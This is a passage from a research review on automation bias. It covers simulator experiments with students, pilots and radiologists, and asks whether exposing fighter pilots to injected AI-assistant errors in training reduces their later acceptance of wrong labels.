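The timing data don't rule out that a student saw the contradiction and dismissed it in an instant. Noticing the contradiction also probably caused the extra time, so making pilots spend longer on a sensor page may not help much.

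Manzey and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in a second experiment. They stopped the simulation just after students had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis and asked them what they had seen. Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid. Four of them could not report the readings correctly, and three of those remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, which fitted the false diagnosis, when it had been much lower. The fifth knew the readings but followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had similar gaps in their memory.

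The contrast is striking, but it depends on five people. They also answered after deciding, so some may have seen the low flow and then remembered it in a way that fitted their decision.

Some evidence of the same effect comes from outside the laboratory task. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes findings in which people accepted wrong advice after opening enough information to reject it.

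### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of first failure in a process-control simulation. After several trials with a perfect aid, one group received wrong advice and another received none. A control group worked without an aid. Both errors were unexpected, whereas earlier comparisons had confounded the kind of error with how much people expected it. Both made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice.

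This makes sense if people can look at the readings without taking in what they show. People who notice that the advice is missing have to work out the diagnosis from the readings, whereas those given wrong advice already have an answer and need only glance at the readings to confirm it.

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, used the same life-support simulation as Manzey and colleagues and a similar method. When the advice was correct, the 49 participants got an average of 89% of their repair orders right. At the first failure, when the advice was wrong, this fell to 17%. At the second, when the advice was missing, it was 66%. Everyone got the wrong advice first, so they may have done better at the second failure because they had learned from the first or because missing advice is easier to deal with.

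The 17% is far below the 57% of aided students who identified the fault correctly in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. The measures differ, though, because each further wrong repair order lowers the score that Clegg and colleagues used. Their participants had also trained on the simulation for only about an hour. If the short training explains part of the gap, fighter pilots who are very good at reading raw signals should do better than these figures suggest, but none of these experiments tested that.

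Clegg and colleagues were mainly studying fatigue, so they tested some people at 5 am and others at 5 pm. The 5 pm group checked the wrong advice no more thoroughly than correct advice. The 5 am group checked the wrong advice more thoroughly, but their repair orders were not significantly more accurate. One would expect this result if people weren't comparing what they saw with the advice. However, scores were so low that a small benefit from checking would have been hard to detect.

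The finding that wrong advice does more damage than missing advice is no reason to worry less about a fighter pilot's assistant missing a problem. An alarm told Clegg's participants about every fault, so they knew there was a problem even when the aid offered no diagnosis. When an assistant misses a problem, the pilot gets no alarm. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

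### First failures with AI advice

The aids in these experiments displayed short diagnostic messages. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued for its answers. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer. For one group, the AI was right in the first four conversations, and the students learned this after each one. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. When the AI's answer was false, 23 of 24 students adopted it. In another group, where the AI had been wrong in two of the first four conversations, 15 of 21 adopted the false answer.

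The run of correct answers only partly explains this. When the reliable AI disagreed with students, it persuaded 80% of them in the first conversation and 95% by the fourth. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to start with high reliance and reduce it only when they see errors. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports this, since students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a false one than students who had seen five. Never having seen the assistant fail may matter more than how long it has been right. If so, a pilot could be vulnerable to a new assistant's first failure after only a few good sorties.

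The students in Jones's experiment had no instruments to consult, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The result therefore shows how readily people defer to an AI when they can't check it. A pilot is in the same position when the sensor data are ambiguous or there is no time to look at them.

Jones and colleagues also found that experience helped little without feedback. When students didn't learn the right answers, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. A pilot who seldom finds out whether a label was correct is in a similar position. The pilot only has to see no bad consequences for the feedback loop to reduce checking, so an undiscovered error can encourage complacency as much as a correct label does.

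Professionals also follow wrong advice from an assistant that was right at first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The lower figure covers all 12 wrong suggestions, so the problem probably continued well past the first.

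In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people caught some of the errors in an aid's advice on manoeuvres, but they still followed it 56.6% of the time over eight trials when it was wrong, compared with 75.3% when it was right.

No comparable study has tested a first failure with fighter pilots. The closest is the mission in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator experiment that gave participants three good recommendations followed by two bad ones. But some participants had already received bad advice in an earlier mission.

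### Learning, suspicion or a warning

If people do handle later failures better, there are at least three possible reasons. They may have learned to recognise the assistant's errors, become suspicious of everything it produces, or learned only that it can make errors. If knowing that it can make errors is enough, a briefing could replace the simulator session. If suspicion is the reason, the session will also cause pilots to reject good advice.

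A general warning doesn't seem to be enough. Manzey and colleagues explicitly warned their students, but 18 of 42 still followed the false diagnosis. A failure someone has just experienced is a much more vivid warning, but it might make people careful for a while without teaching them what to look for.

The evidence that an apparent mistake makes people suspicious of an AI is weak. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. When participants had received advice that contradicted a strong belief and barely changed their minds, they revised their beliefs on the next task in only 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. This is consistent with an apparent mistake putting people off the AI's next recommendation, good or bad, but the evidence was mixed after adding statistical controls.

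The chatbot experiment offers slight evidence that students learned. Jones and colleagues report percentages from which one can calculate how often students accepted true and false answers in the final conversation.

| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Accepted a true answer | Accepted a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 15 of 16 (94%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Two right, two wrong | 20 of 23 (87%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |

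Students who had seen errors accepted far fewer false answers and only slightly fewer true ones. General suspicion should have reduced both by similar amounts. But the groups were small, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

A failure can also make people suspicious of only that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that people who had experienced missed alarms in training became more careful about missed alarms but no more careful about wrong diagnoses. To tell whether experiencing an error teaches pilots more than a warning does, an instructor would need to compare pilots who have experienced one with pilots who have only heard about it.

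### Checking that a pilot has made the comparison

If a squadron required its pilots to open the sensor page before accepting any hostile label, the simulator log might show perfect compliance even if some pilots never compared the sensor readings with the label. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis would have passed such a check. To find out what went wrong, the instructor needs to know what information the pilot took in, as well as which pages the pilot opened.

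| Why the pilot accepted a wrong label | What the log shows | What the pilot can report |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | At least one necessary reading left unopened | Nothing about that reading |
| Looking without seeing | Every necessary reading opened | A wrong value, or none |
| Discounting the evidence | Every necessary reading opened | The correct value and the conflict with the label |

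Eye tracking can't reliably separate the last two cases. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, warn trainers against relying on it as their only evidence. An instructor could instead use Manzey and colleagues' method of pausing the simulator just after a decision and asking the pilot what the readings were. The pauses should be rare and follow correct labels as well as wrong ones. Otherwise pilots may memorise readings for the instructor, or take a pause to mean they have made a mistake.

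Another exercise would have pilots say, before opening the page, what they expect to see if the label is right. For a missile radar, that might be a particular frequency and scan pattern. Having something specific to compare with the reading should make a mismatch harder to overlook. This takes time that a pilot may not have in combat, so it would probably work best as a drill that pilots learn to do faster with practice. Both methods are inferences from work with students, and researchers would still need to test them with fighter pilots.

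A better display may make the comparison easier. Wickens describes experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft into conflict. Half the participants had an extra display with a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, and they handled this first failure much better than the rest. Their display showed the recommended path and the surrounding traffic together. A pilot who has to remember a label and open a separate page is more likely to look without comparing the two.

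## Whether failures met in training reduce later over-reliance

People who have already seen an assistant make a mistake seem less likely to accept its next one. The best evidence comes from two experiments in Berlin with a simulated life-support system. In the larger one, 9 of 44 students who had received only a warning accepted a false diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 who had also seen the assistant fail earlier that day. Neither experiment involved fighter pilots, and the counts are so small that one student's decision could have changed whether the result was statistically significant.

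### The AutoCAMS task

Both experiments used AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation in which 18 of 42 students followed an aid's first false diagnosis. A repair takes 60 seconds, and a warning light then shows operators whether it was the right one.

Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings someone would need to confirm or reject each diagnosis, and compared them with the mouse-click logs to calculate a checking score:

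- Checking score = necessary readings opened before deciding / all necessary readings

An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75%, and one who looks without seeing can still score 100%.

Simple faults require two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest faults produce the same readings as other faults, so the operator also has to adjust the system and watch how it responds. A fighter pilot would need a similar check if the only way to tell a radar from a decoy were to change course and view it from another angle.

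In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the hardest. Students whose aid carried out the repair itself were the most likely to skip the adjustments. If pilots behave the same way, an instructor who injects only errors that are easy to check will overestimate how well the pilots check.

### Warning people and letting them see a failure

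A training session with injected errors is worthwhile only if it reduces over-reliance more than a briefing does. Both Berlin experiments compared people who had seen the aid fail with people who had only been told that it might.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran the smaller experiment, with 24 participants. During training, one group's aid gave some false diagnoses and the other's did not. Both groups then worked with an aid that was right for some time before it gave a false diagnosis. The group that had seen false diagnoses in training checked the aid significantly more thoroughly afterwards.

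The effect on errors is less clear. Five of the 24 participants accepted the false diagnosis, and they had generally checked less than the others. If the two groups were the same size, the difference in errors would be statistically significant only if all five were in the group that had received just a warning. A split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would occur by chance about 32% of the time. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey claimed that the training improved checking, and they added that it might not remove complacency completely.

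### An early failure and a later one

Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 88 engineering students, that could also give some idea of how long the benefit lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had described the same experiment two years earlier in *Misuse of automation*, with the same students and error counts, so the two publications are a single piece of evidence.

The students spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults without help. On another day they took a 45-minute practical test, and only those who passed went on to the experiment. On the third day the researchers introduced the aid, which carried out repairs itself once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Its diagnoses were all correct during a short practice run. The researchers told every student that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before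 confirming it.

The researchers then divided the students at random into four groups of 22. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for two of the groups and diagnosed it correctly for the other two. One group of each kind then saw five correct diagnoses in half an hour, and the other saw 20 over four half-hour blocks. After that, the aid gave every student a false diagnosis. The researchers had told all the students to expect five blocks so that nobody would guess when the session was about to end.

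| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Accepted it after a warning only | Accepted it after a warning and an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one earlier failure reduced the share of students who accepted the false diagnosis by about 16 percentage points. This reduction was in addition to any effect of the warning, which the experiment couldn't measure because every student received it.

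The difference is statistically significant by the test the researchers used, but only just by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.049), which suits small counts better. If one fewer student in the groups given only a warning had accepted the false diagnosis, the p-value would have been 0.09. The true reduction could reasonably be anywhere from about 2 to 30 percentage points. A 2-point reduction would hardly justify a simulator session, while a 30-point reduction would prevent most of these errors.

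The researchers did not analyse the students who caught the early false diagnosis separately from those who fell for it, so it is unclear from this study whether a pilot has to be fooled to benefit. If so, an injected error that most pilots catch would be largely wasted. If noticing an error is enough, instructors can use errors that are easier to catch and spare pilots some embarrassment.

### Whether the benefit lasts

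After five correct diagnoses, the early failure seemed to make a large difference: there were no errors with it and six without it. After 20, it seemed to make almost no difference, with two errors compared with three. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit wore off within two hours.

Errors rose from zero to two among students who had seen an early failure, as one would expect if the benefit was fading. But much of the narrowing came from students who had only been warned, whose errors fell from six to three. That drop can't be a sign of training wearing off, because these students had not seen an early failure. If anything, a longer run of correct diagnoses should have made them more complacent. Chance alone could easily have produced either change.

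The zero-error result is also less impressive than it looks. Even if 15% of students who experienced an early failure would accept a false diagnosis after five correct ones, a group of 22 would still have about a 3% chance of making no errors. The initial effect may have been smaller than it appears, in which case it also declined less.

The counts also do not show that the benefit lasted. Taken alone, the results after 20 correct diagnoses are compatible with anything from a 25-point reduction in errors to a 16-point increase. Manzey and colleagues found that the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on errors, but there were so few errors that they could have missed a substantial effect.

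If the true error rates were 20% with a warning and 5% with an earlier failure, researchers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after any particular delay. Finding 150 fighter pilots for each delay would be very hard. Testing the same few pilots repeatedly doesn't solve this, because every wrong label in the test gives them more training. Researchers might need fewer pilots if they measured something finer than acceptance or rejection, such as how soon a pilot looks at the conflicting evidence.

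The longest interval in the experiment was also only about two hours, within a single session. A pilot may go weeks between a simulator session and the flight on which the assistant fails, and see many correct labels in between. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that complacency usually develops over months or years at work, and that they had to compress this into a few hours.

### Trust recovered while checking stayed high

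The students who saw 20 correct diagnoses rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end of the session. The researchers placed this question among 17 others about trust and reliability to make its purpose less obvious.

In the group with only a warning, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the false diagnosis at the end. In the group with an early failure, trust fell sharply at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The researchers estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single false one. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

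Checking followed a different pattern. While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. The gap did not shrink significantly over the four blocks. An instructor who looked only at the trust ratings might have decided that the early failure was losing its effect and scheduled another, even though the students were still opening nearly all the necessary readings.

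A possible explanation is that trust ratings reflect a person's running estimate of how often the aid is wrong, while checking can become a habit. Suppose a student starts the session as if they had already seen ten diagnoses, one of them wrong. After five correct diagnoses, the student has seen one error in 15, an estimated error rate of 6.7%. A student who also saw an early failure has seen two errors in 16, or 12.5%. The second student needs 20 correct diagnoses in total to lower the estimate to two in 31, or 6.5%, about the same as the first student's estimate after five.

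Trust that depended on such an estimate would recover slowly, as the ratings did. Students who kept adjusting their checking to the estimate would also check less as correct diagnoses accumulated, but those with an early failure showed no measurable decline. If the failure gave them a habit of checking and not just a lower opinion of the aid, the benefit might last after they had forgotten the failure. The experiment was too short to test this, and with 22 students in each group, it could easily have missed a slow decline in checking.

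The extra checking took little effort. If each diagnosis needed three readings, a student would need to open 60 over the session. At these rates, students who had only a warning would skip about five, and those who had an early failure would skip about two. The groups took about the same time to decide. However, opening a reading in AutoCAMS takes one click, while a pilot may have to look away from an opponent to check.

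The students who saw an early failure may have made fewer errors for reasons other than more checking. The checking scores come from the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, whose error counts were almost the same. The large difference in errors was between the groups that saw five correct diagnoses, and Manzey and colleagues do not compare those groups' checking. Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, five had opened every necessary reading. The early failure may have helped partly by making students pay more attention to readings they would have opened anyway. If so, an instructor who scores pilots on which pages they open would miss some of the benefit.

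### The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The results from Berlin are compatible with this conclusion, because they show that training reduced the bias without eliminating it. Even in the most favourable experiment, two of the 44 students who met an early failure in training still accepted a false diagnosis.

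Manzey co-wrote both the review and the reports of the larger experiment, and he and his colleagues do not treat them as conflicting. When they suggest that trainers consider letting operators experience failures, they cite the review in support, along with the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey.

The review and the experiments agree that instructions do not reliably prevent over-reliance, since many students accepted a false diagnosis despite an explicit warning. They disagree mainly about whether exposure to failures in training helps at all. The larger experiment is evidence that it does, and the smaller one shows that it can at least improve checking. But one fragile result from students does not establish how far an air force could rely on this training. If about one trained pilot in 20 still accepted a wrong label, that might be tolerable when the assistant is suggesting a route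 but not when it is identifying a target. For irreversible decisions, the air force would still need other safeguards, such as requiring a second source before a pilot fires. Adding a second person would not fully solve the problem either, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

### The missing half of the result

Calibrated reliance also means accepting correct advice. For the larger Berlin experiment, Manzey and colleagues report how many students accepted a false diagnosis but not how many rejected a correct one. Students who had seen a failure may have become better at telling correct diagnoses from false ones, or just more likely to reject any diagnosis.

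Whether the training is worthwhile could depend on how often it makes pilots reject correct advice. Suppose an assistant labels 1,000 radar tracks and gets ten of them wrong. If the training has the same effect on pilots as it had on the students, they will accept about 1.6 fewer of the ten wrong labels. But if it also makes them reject one percentage point more of the 990 correct labels, they will reject about ten more correct labels. The training would then do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong label is at least six times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. That is surely true when the assistant labels an airliner as hostile, but it may not be true of many everyday recommendations.

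The high checking scores don't show whether the training produces calibrated reliance. Students were told to check every diagnosis, and a student who checked a correct one before accepting it lost only a little time. In a cockpit, the same behaviour could be under-reliance if the label was very likely to be right and the check took more time than the pilot could spare.

### Evidence from newer AI systems

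In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes error injection, in which doctors train in simulations where the AI's recommendations are intentionally wrong. It also proposes that doctors make their own assessment before seeing the AI's and pause when the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside.

The paper cites a randomised experiment with written cases, in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations of its output did not fully correct this. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a large language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. These trials are good evidence that doctors need some protection, but they did not test whether practising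 on wrong advice provides it.

The chatbot experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues comes closer. The AI's final answer could be true or false, which allowed a measurement that the Berlin experiment lacks. There was slight evidence that seeing mistakes made students more discerning. But the students were tested in the same series of conversations in which they saw the mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how long any improvement would last.

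Most students who had seen the chatbot make mistakes still accepted its false answer, whereas only 5% of the AutoCAMS students with an early failure accepted the final false diagnosis. The tasks differ in many ways, but one important difference is that the AutoCAMS students could look at the raw data, while the chatbot students had nothing to consult. Seeing an error gives people a reason to check, but this is of limited use if they have no way to do so. If this explains much of the gap in acceptance rates, error injection should help pilots most with labels they can compare with an independent sensor, and least with labels they cannot check.

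### From students to fighter pilots

Pilots are prone to the over-reliance that this training is meant to reduce. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used aids for handling ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice improved their decisions considerably, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those without an aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended what to do than when it only identified the type of icing. The experiment shows that flying skill does not prevent people from following wrong advice, but it does not show whether experiencing an earlier failure would have helped them.

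How much fighter pilots would gain from this training depends partly on how often they accept wrong labels without it. In experiments with AutoCAMS, the share of people who accepted a false diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 75%, even though the simulation was much the same. A pilot who already rejects nearly all wrong labels has little to gain from error injection and could still become too suspicious. An instructor can check whether a pilot accepts a wrong label by injecting one beforehand, although that test will also start the pilot's training.

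Practice in working without the aid may explain some of this variation. In one of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 5 of 14 students using an aid that carried out repairs accepted its first false diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 in the other. The group of 44 had passed a practical test of fault-finding, while the group of 14 had passed a questionnaire about it. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers did not set out to test it. But it is plausible that people who are good at diagnosing faults from raw data notice more readily when a diagnosis doesn't fit.

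Fighter pilots might also rely less heavily on the assistant if they spent time identifying radars from raw signals with it switched off, and this would not teach them to distrust it. A fair test of error injection should therefore compare it with more than a warning. One group of pilots could train with injected errors, another could train for the same number of simulator hours with an assistant that is always right, and a third could spend those hours classifying signals unaided. All three would receive the same briefing. Several weeks later, they would fly the same new scenario with a mixture of correct and wrong labels, and the researchers would measure how many of each the pilots accepted and how long they took.

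## Whether practice with one kind of error protects against others

Suppose an instructor hides an enemy fighter from the AI assistant twice in a simulator session. The pilot overlooks the fighter the first time, finds it the second time and learns to search the raw radar picture whenever the display shows no threats. A week later, the assistant labels an airliner hostile. The new habit doesn't help, because the display now shows a threat. The pilot has to compare the label with the evidence behind it, which he or she didn't practice in the session.

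Transfer is the effect of practice at one task on performance at another. Experiments with students suggest that practice with misses mostly doesn't transfer to wrong recommendations. If it did, an instructor could inject whichever error was easiest to stage and expect general protection. When pilots practised on varied equipment failures, some of what they learned did transfer to new failures, but those failures had more in common than a miss and a wrong recommendation do.

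### Training on missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues tested transfer with 24 engineering students and the AutoCAMS life-support simulation. They excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The students spent one day learning to find and manage faults by hand and another learning to use an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the repair actions.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for one group and caught all ten for the other. To make sure students noticed the misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute block.

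In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the 10th, handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th. A student made an omission error by not acknowledging a missed fault before a measurement such as oxygen went well outside its normal range.

| Failure in the test | Warned only | Warned and trained on two misses |
|---|---|---|
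| First miss | 80% overlooked it | 18.2% overlooked it |
| Second miss | 22.2% overlooked it | 18.2% overlooked it |
| False diagnosis | About 74% of all students accepted it | Almost the same share in each group |

The figures for the first miss match 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so two of the 23 seem to have been left out of the comparison, and Bahner and colleagues do not explain why. The difference would still be statistically significant even if both omitted students had been warned and had caught the miss (p = 0.04, two-sided Fisher's exact test).

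By the second miss, the students who had only been warned had nearly caught up. A single miss during the test seems to have helped them about as much as two misses in training had helped the others. The training therefore mostly helped with the first failure. That could still justify it for fighter pilots, since a pilot who overlooks the first missile may not survive to learn from the mistake.

Practice with misses did not visibly protect students against the false diagnosis, which 17 of the 23 accepted. But by then every student had experienced two misses in the test, so no group without that experience remained. The first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, allow a cleaner comparison. The two groups did not differ significantly in how thoroughly they checked those diagnoses, and on average students opened only about 60% of the necessary readings.

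The groups were too small to rule out some transfer. Each had about a dozen students, but a study would need about 40 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point drop in acceptance of the false diagnosis. The results are good evidence that practice with misses protects far better against misses than against false diagnoses, but weaker evidence that it gives no protection against false diagnoses.

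### The cost of watching for misses

Students who had experienced misses in training also checked more readings when nothing seemed wrong. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened an average of 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for the students who had only been warned. If that difference held throughout the test, they opened about 460 more readings than the warned students. In the larger Berlin experiment on false diagnoses, the extra checking came to only about three readings over a whole session.

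The demands on the pilot differ because guarding against misses takes attention throughout the flight, and in a single-seat fighter the pilot has to take that attention from other tasks. An instructor who trains pilots to look for missed threats should therefore measure how well they fly and fight while looking.

It is also unclear how much the extra looking helped. Students who caught the first miss had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who overlooked it. They may have chosen better readings or paid more attention to them, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The most useful lesson for a pilot might be where and when to look, since looking everywhere more often takes time and attention.

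### Why the lesson stayed narrow

During training, the students who experienced misses also saw the aid raise eight alarms, each with a correct diagnosis. They had good reason to trust its diagnoses but not to rely on it to raise an alarm every time. If an instructor injects only misses, trainees will likewise see only correct labels.

Bahner and colleagues report the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look around more when there was no alarm. The researchers had not planned that analysis and treat it cautiously. Still, the two experiments suggest that people learn about the particular function they have seen fail.

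Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable because it is what Lee and See call specificity. A pilot who has seen the assistant miss threats shouldn't start rejecting its labels if the labels are good. But specificity helps only if the failures in training resemble those in service. A pilot whose simulator assistant never mislabelled anything may have a precise but mistaken idea of where the real one fails. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

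The two kinds of error also seemed unrelated within individuals. Students who accepted the false diagnosis had not overlooked more misses than the others or looked around less when there was no alarm. If pilots are similar, one who finds every hidden fighter could still be quick to accept a wrong label, so an instructor would have to test for each weakness separately.

Earlier checking was a better predictor of whether students would accept the false diagnosis. Students who rejected it had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. About four in five of those who accepted it did so without opening every necessary reading. Instructors may therefore be able to use simulator logs to identify, before the assistant makes any error, pilots who have stopped checking. The logs will not help them identify pilots who open the readings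 but miss what they show.

### A test one week later

The Berlin students trained and took the test on the same day. In a later process-control experiment, researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours and brought them back a week later for a three-hour test. One group trained with automation that detected, diagnosed and repaired every fault correctly. A second group trained with automation that detected the faults but misdiagnosed some, and a third with automation that failed to detect some. In the test, every participant faced both a misdiagnosed fault and an undetected one.

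People who had trained on misses showed very high automation bias when they met a misdiagnosis. This fits the Berlin results, and the explanation may be the same. During training, the automation's only errors had been failures to report a fault, so people had no experience that would make them doubt its diagnoses. They may also have felt that the hard part was over once the automation had detected the fault, though the experiment did not test this.

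Across the experiment, automation bias led to many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Training only on misses would therefore have left people unprepared for the more damaging failure. In air combat, misses could be more damaging, since a missed missile may kill the pilot, while a wrong label may matter little if the pilot does not intend to fire.

The training had also left the groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. By then everyone was working with the same automation and seeing the same failures, so recent experience may have outweighed what they had learned a week before. The training may still have had an effect, since in the larger Berlin experiment checking stayed high even as trust recovered.

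In another experiment, forty people trained for three hours with automation that was either always right or right only half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either always right or right 60% of the time. The automation's reliability in training did not strongly affect their later performance or complacency. Frequent failures in training do not necessarily make people more careful, perhaps because people soon form a new opinion of the automation they are using.

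### Misses and false alarms in a drone task

A wrong hostile label on an airliner is close to a false alarm, because in both cases the software reports a threat that isn't there. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) compared false alarms with misses in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with help from a collision-avoidance aid. According to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a 2025 presentation by co-author Yamani, the conditions included an aid that was always right and aids that were right 70% of the time, one prone to misses and another to false alarms.

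Misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts but affected behaviour differently. People were more likely to act on an alert if the aid was prone to misses, and more likely to accept the absence of one if it was prone to false alarms.

A hypothetical case shows why this response is sensible. Suppose that 50 of 100 drone encounters would end in a collision without action, and an aid classifies 70 of the 100 correctly. If all 30 errors are misses, the aid gives 20 alerts, all correct, and stays silent 80 times, 30 of them wrongly. If all 30 are false alarms, it gives 80 alerts, 30 of them wrong, and stays silent 20 times, always correctly. Users should therefore obey every alert but doubt the silences when the aid's only errors are misses, and trust every silence but doubt the alerts when its only errors are false alarms.

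An instructor can't tell from a drop in a pilot's trust rating which habit has changed. Two pilots could report the same loss of trust after a session, one because they now look for missed threats when the display shows none, and the other because they now question whether contacts labeled hostile really are.

The drone experiment measured how people behaved while using a particular aid, but did not test whether they carried those habits over to another one. Yamani also acknowledges that error rates of about 30% are unrealistically high. With so many errors, people can quickly work out which kind an aid makes. A fighter pilot whose assistant is usually right may see too few errors to notice any pattern, which is an argument for showing the pattern in a simulator.

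### When distrust spreads but skill does not

Distrust of one automated aid sometimes spreads to others. In Jackson's (2026) *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two automated drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable, and the other was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Participants trusted and used the perfect drone less when the other was right only 60% of the time. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

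These findings may be compatible with the Berlin results. Two drones do the same job, so it is natural to judge one by the other, whereas raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault are different jobs. A pilot with two uncrewed wingmen running the same software would be right to suspect both after one made a mistake. That suspicion would be less justified if the wingmen ran mission autonomy from different companies.

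Distrust can also spread without any improvement in catching errors. The participants who used the perfect drone less had no errors to catch, so they only lost some of its benefit. A session on misses could likewise lead a pilot to reject more good labels without catching more bad ones.

### Practising on varied problems

An instructor can't stage every possible failure, so it would help to find a kind of practice that does transfer to new ones. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments with pilots at Delft University of Technology. The experiments involved failures of engines, instruments and autopilots rather than wrong advice from an AI, and none of the participants were selected as fighter pilots.

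In a 2018 experiment, 20 airline pilots practised flying a simulated light twin-engine aircraft with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. Ten of them knew which failure was coming and practised each kind in one long run of similar flights. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They met the failures in a mixed order, and the timing, the wind and the affected side of the aircraft varied. Both groups flew for about half an hour.

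All 20 pilots then flew a circuit in which the right engine lost most of its power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied, unannounced practice landed on the runway. Two of the other ten did, and four in that group lost control of the aircraft. The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify the failures during training, so an instructor judging the two methods by performance in practice would have chosen the less effective one.

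The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to what they had practised, in which the airspeed indicator fell further and further below the true speed. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The varied practice seems to have prepared pilots for a new combination of familiar problems but not for surprises in general. Similarly, varied practice with wrong labels might help a pilot question a new kind of wrong label but do little to help them notice a missing alert.

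The researchers changed both the variety and the warnings, so it is unclear which made the difference. *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (van Leeuwen, 2020) came closer to isolating the warnings. Twenty private pilots spent two hours learning to use an autopilot and met the same five failures twice each, in the same order. Ten had to work out the problem themselves on the first attempt, while the other ten learned beforehand what would fail and what to do about it. The test had six failures, four new and two repeated from training.

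Pilots who had solved problems on their own were somewhat faster with the new failures, while those who had learned set procedures did slightly better with the repeated ones. The advantages for new failures were small to medium, but none of the overall differences was statistically significant. With only ten pilots in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment had little chance of confirming effects of that size.

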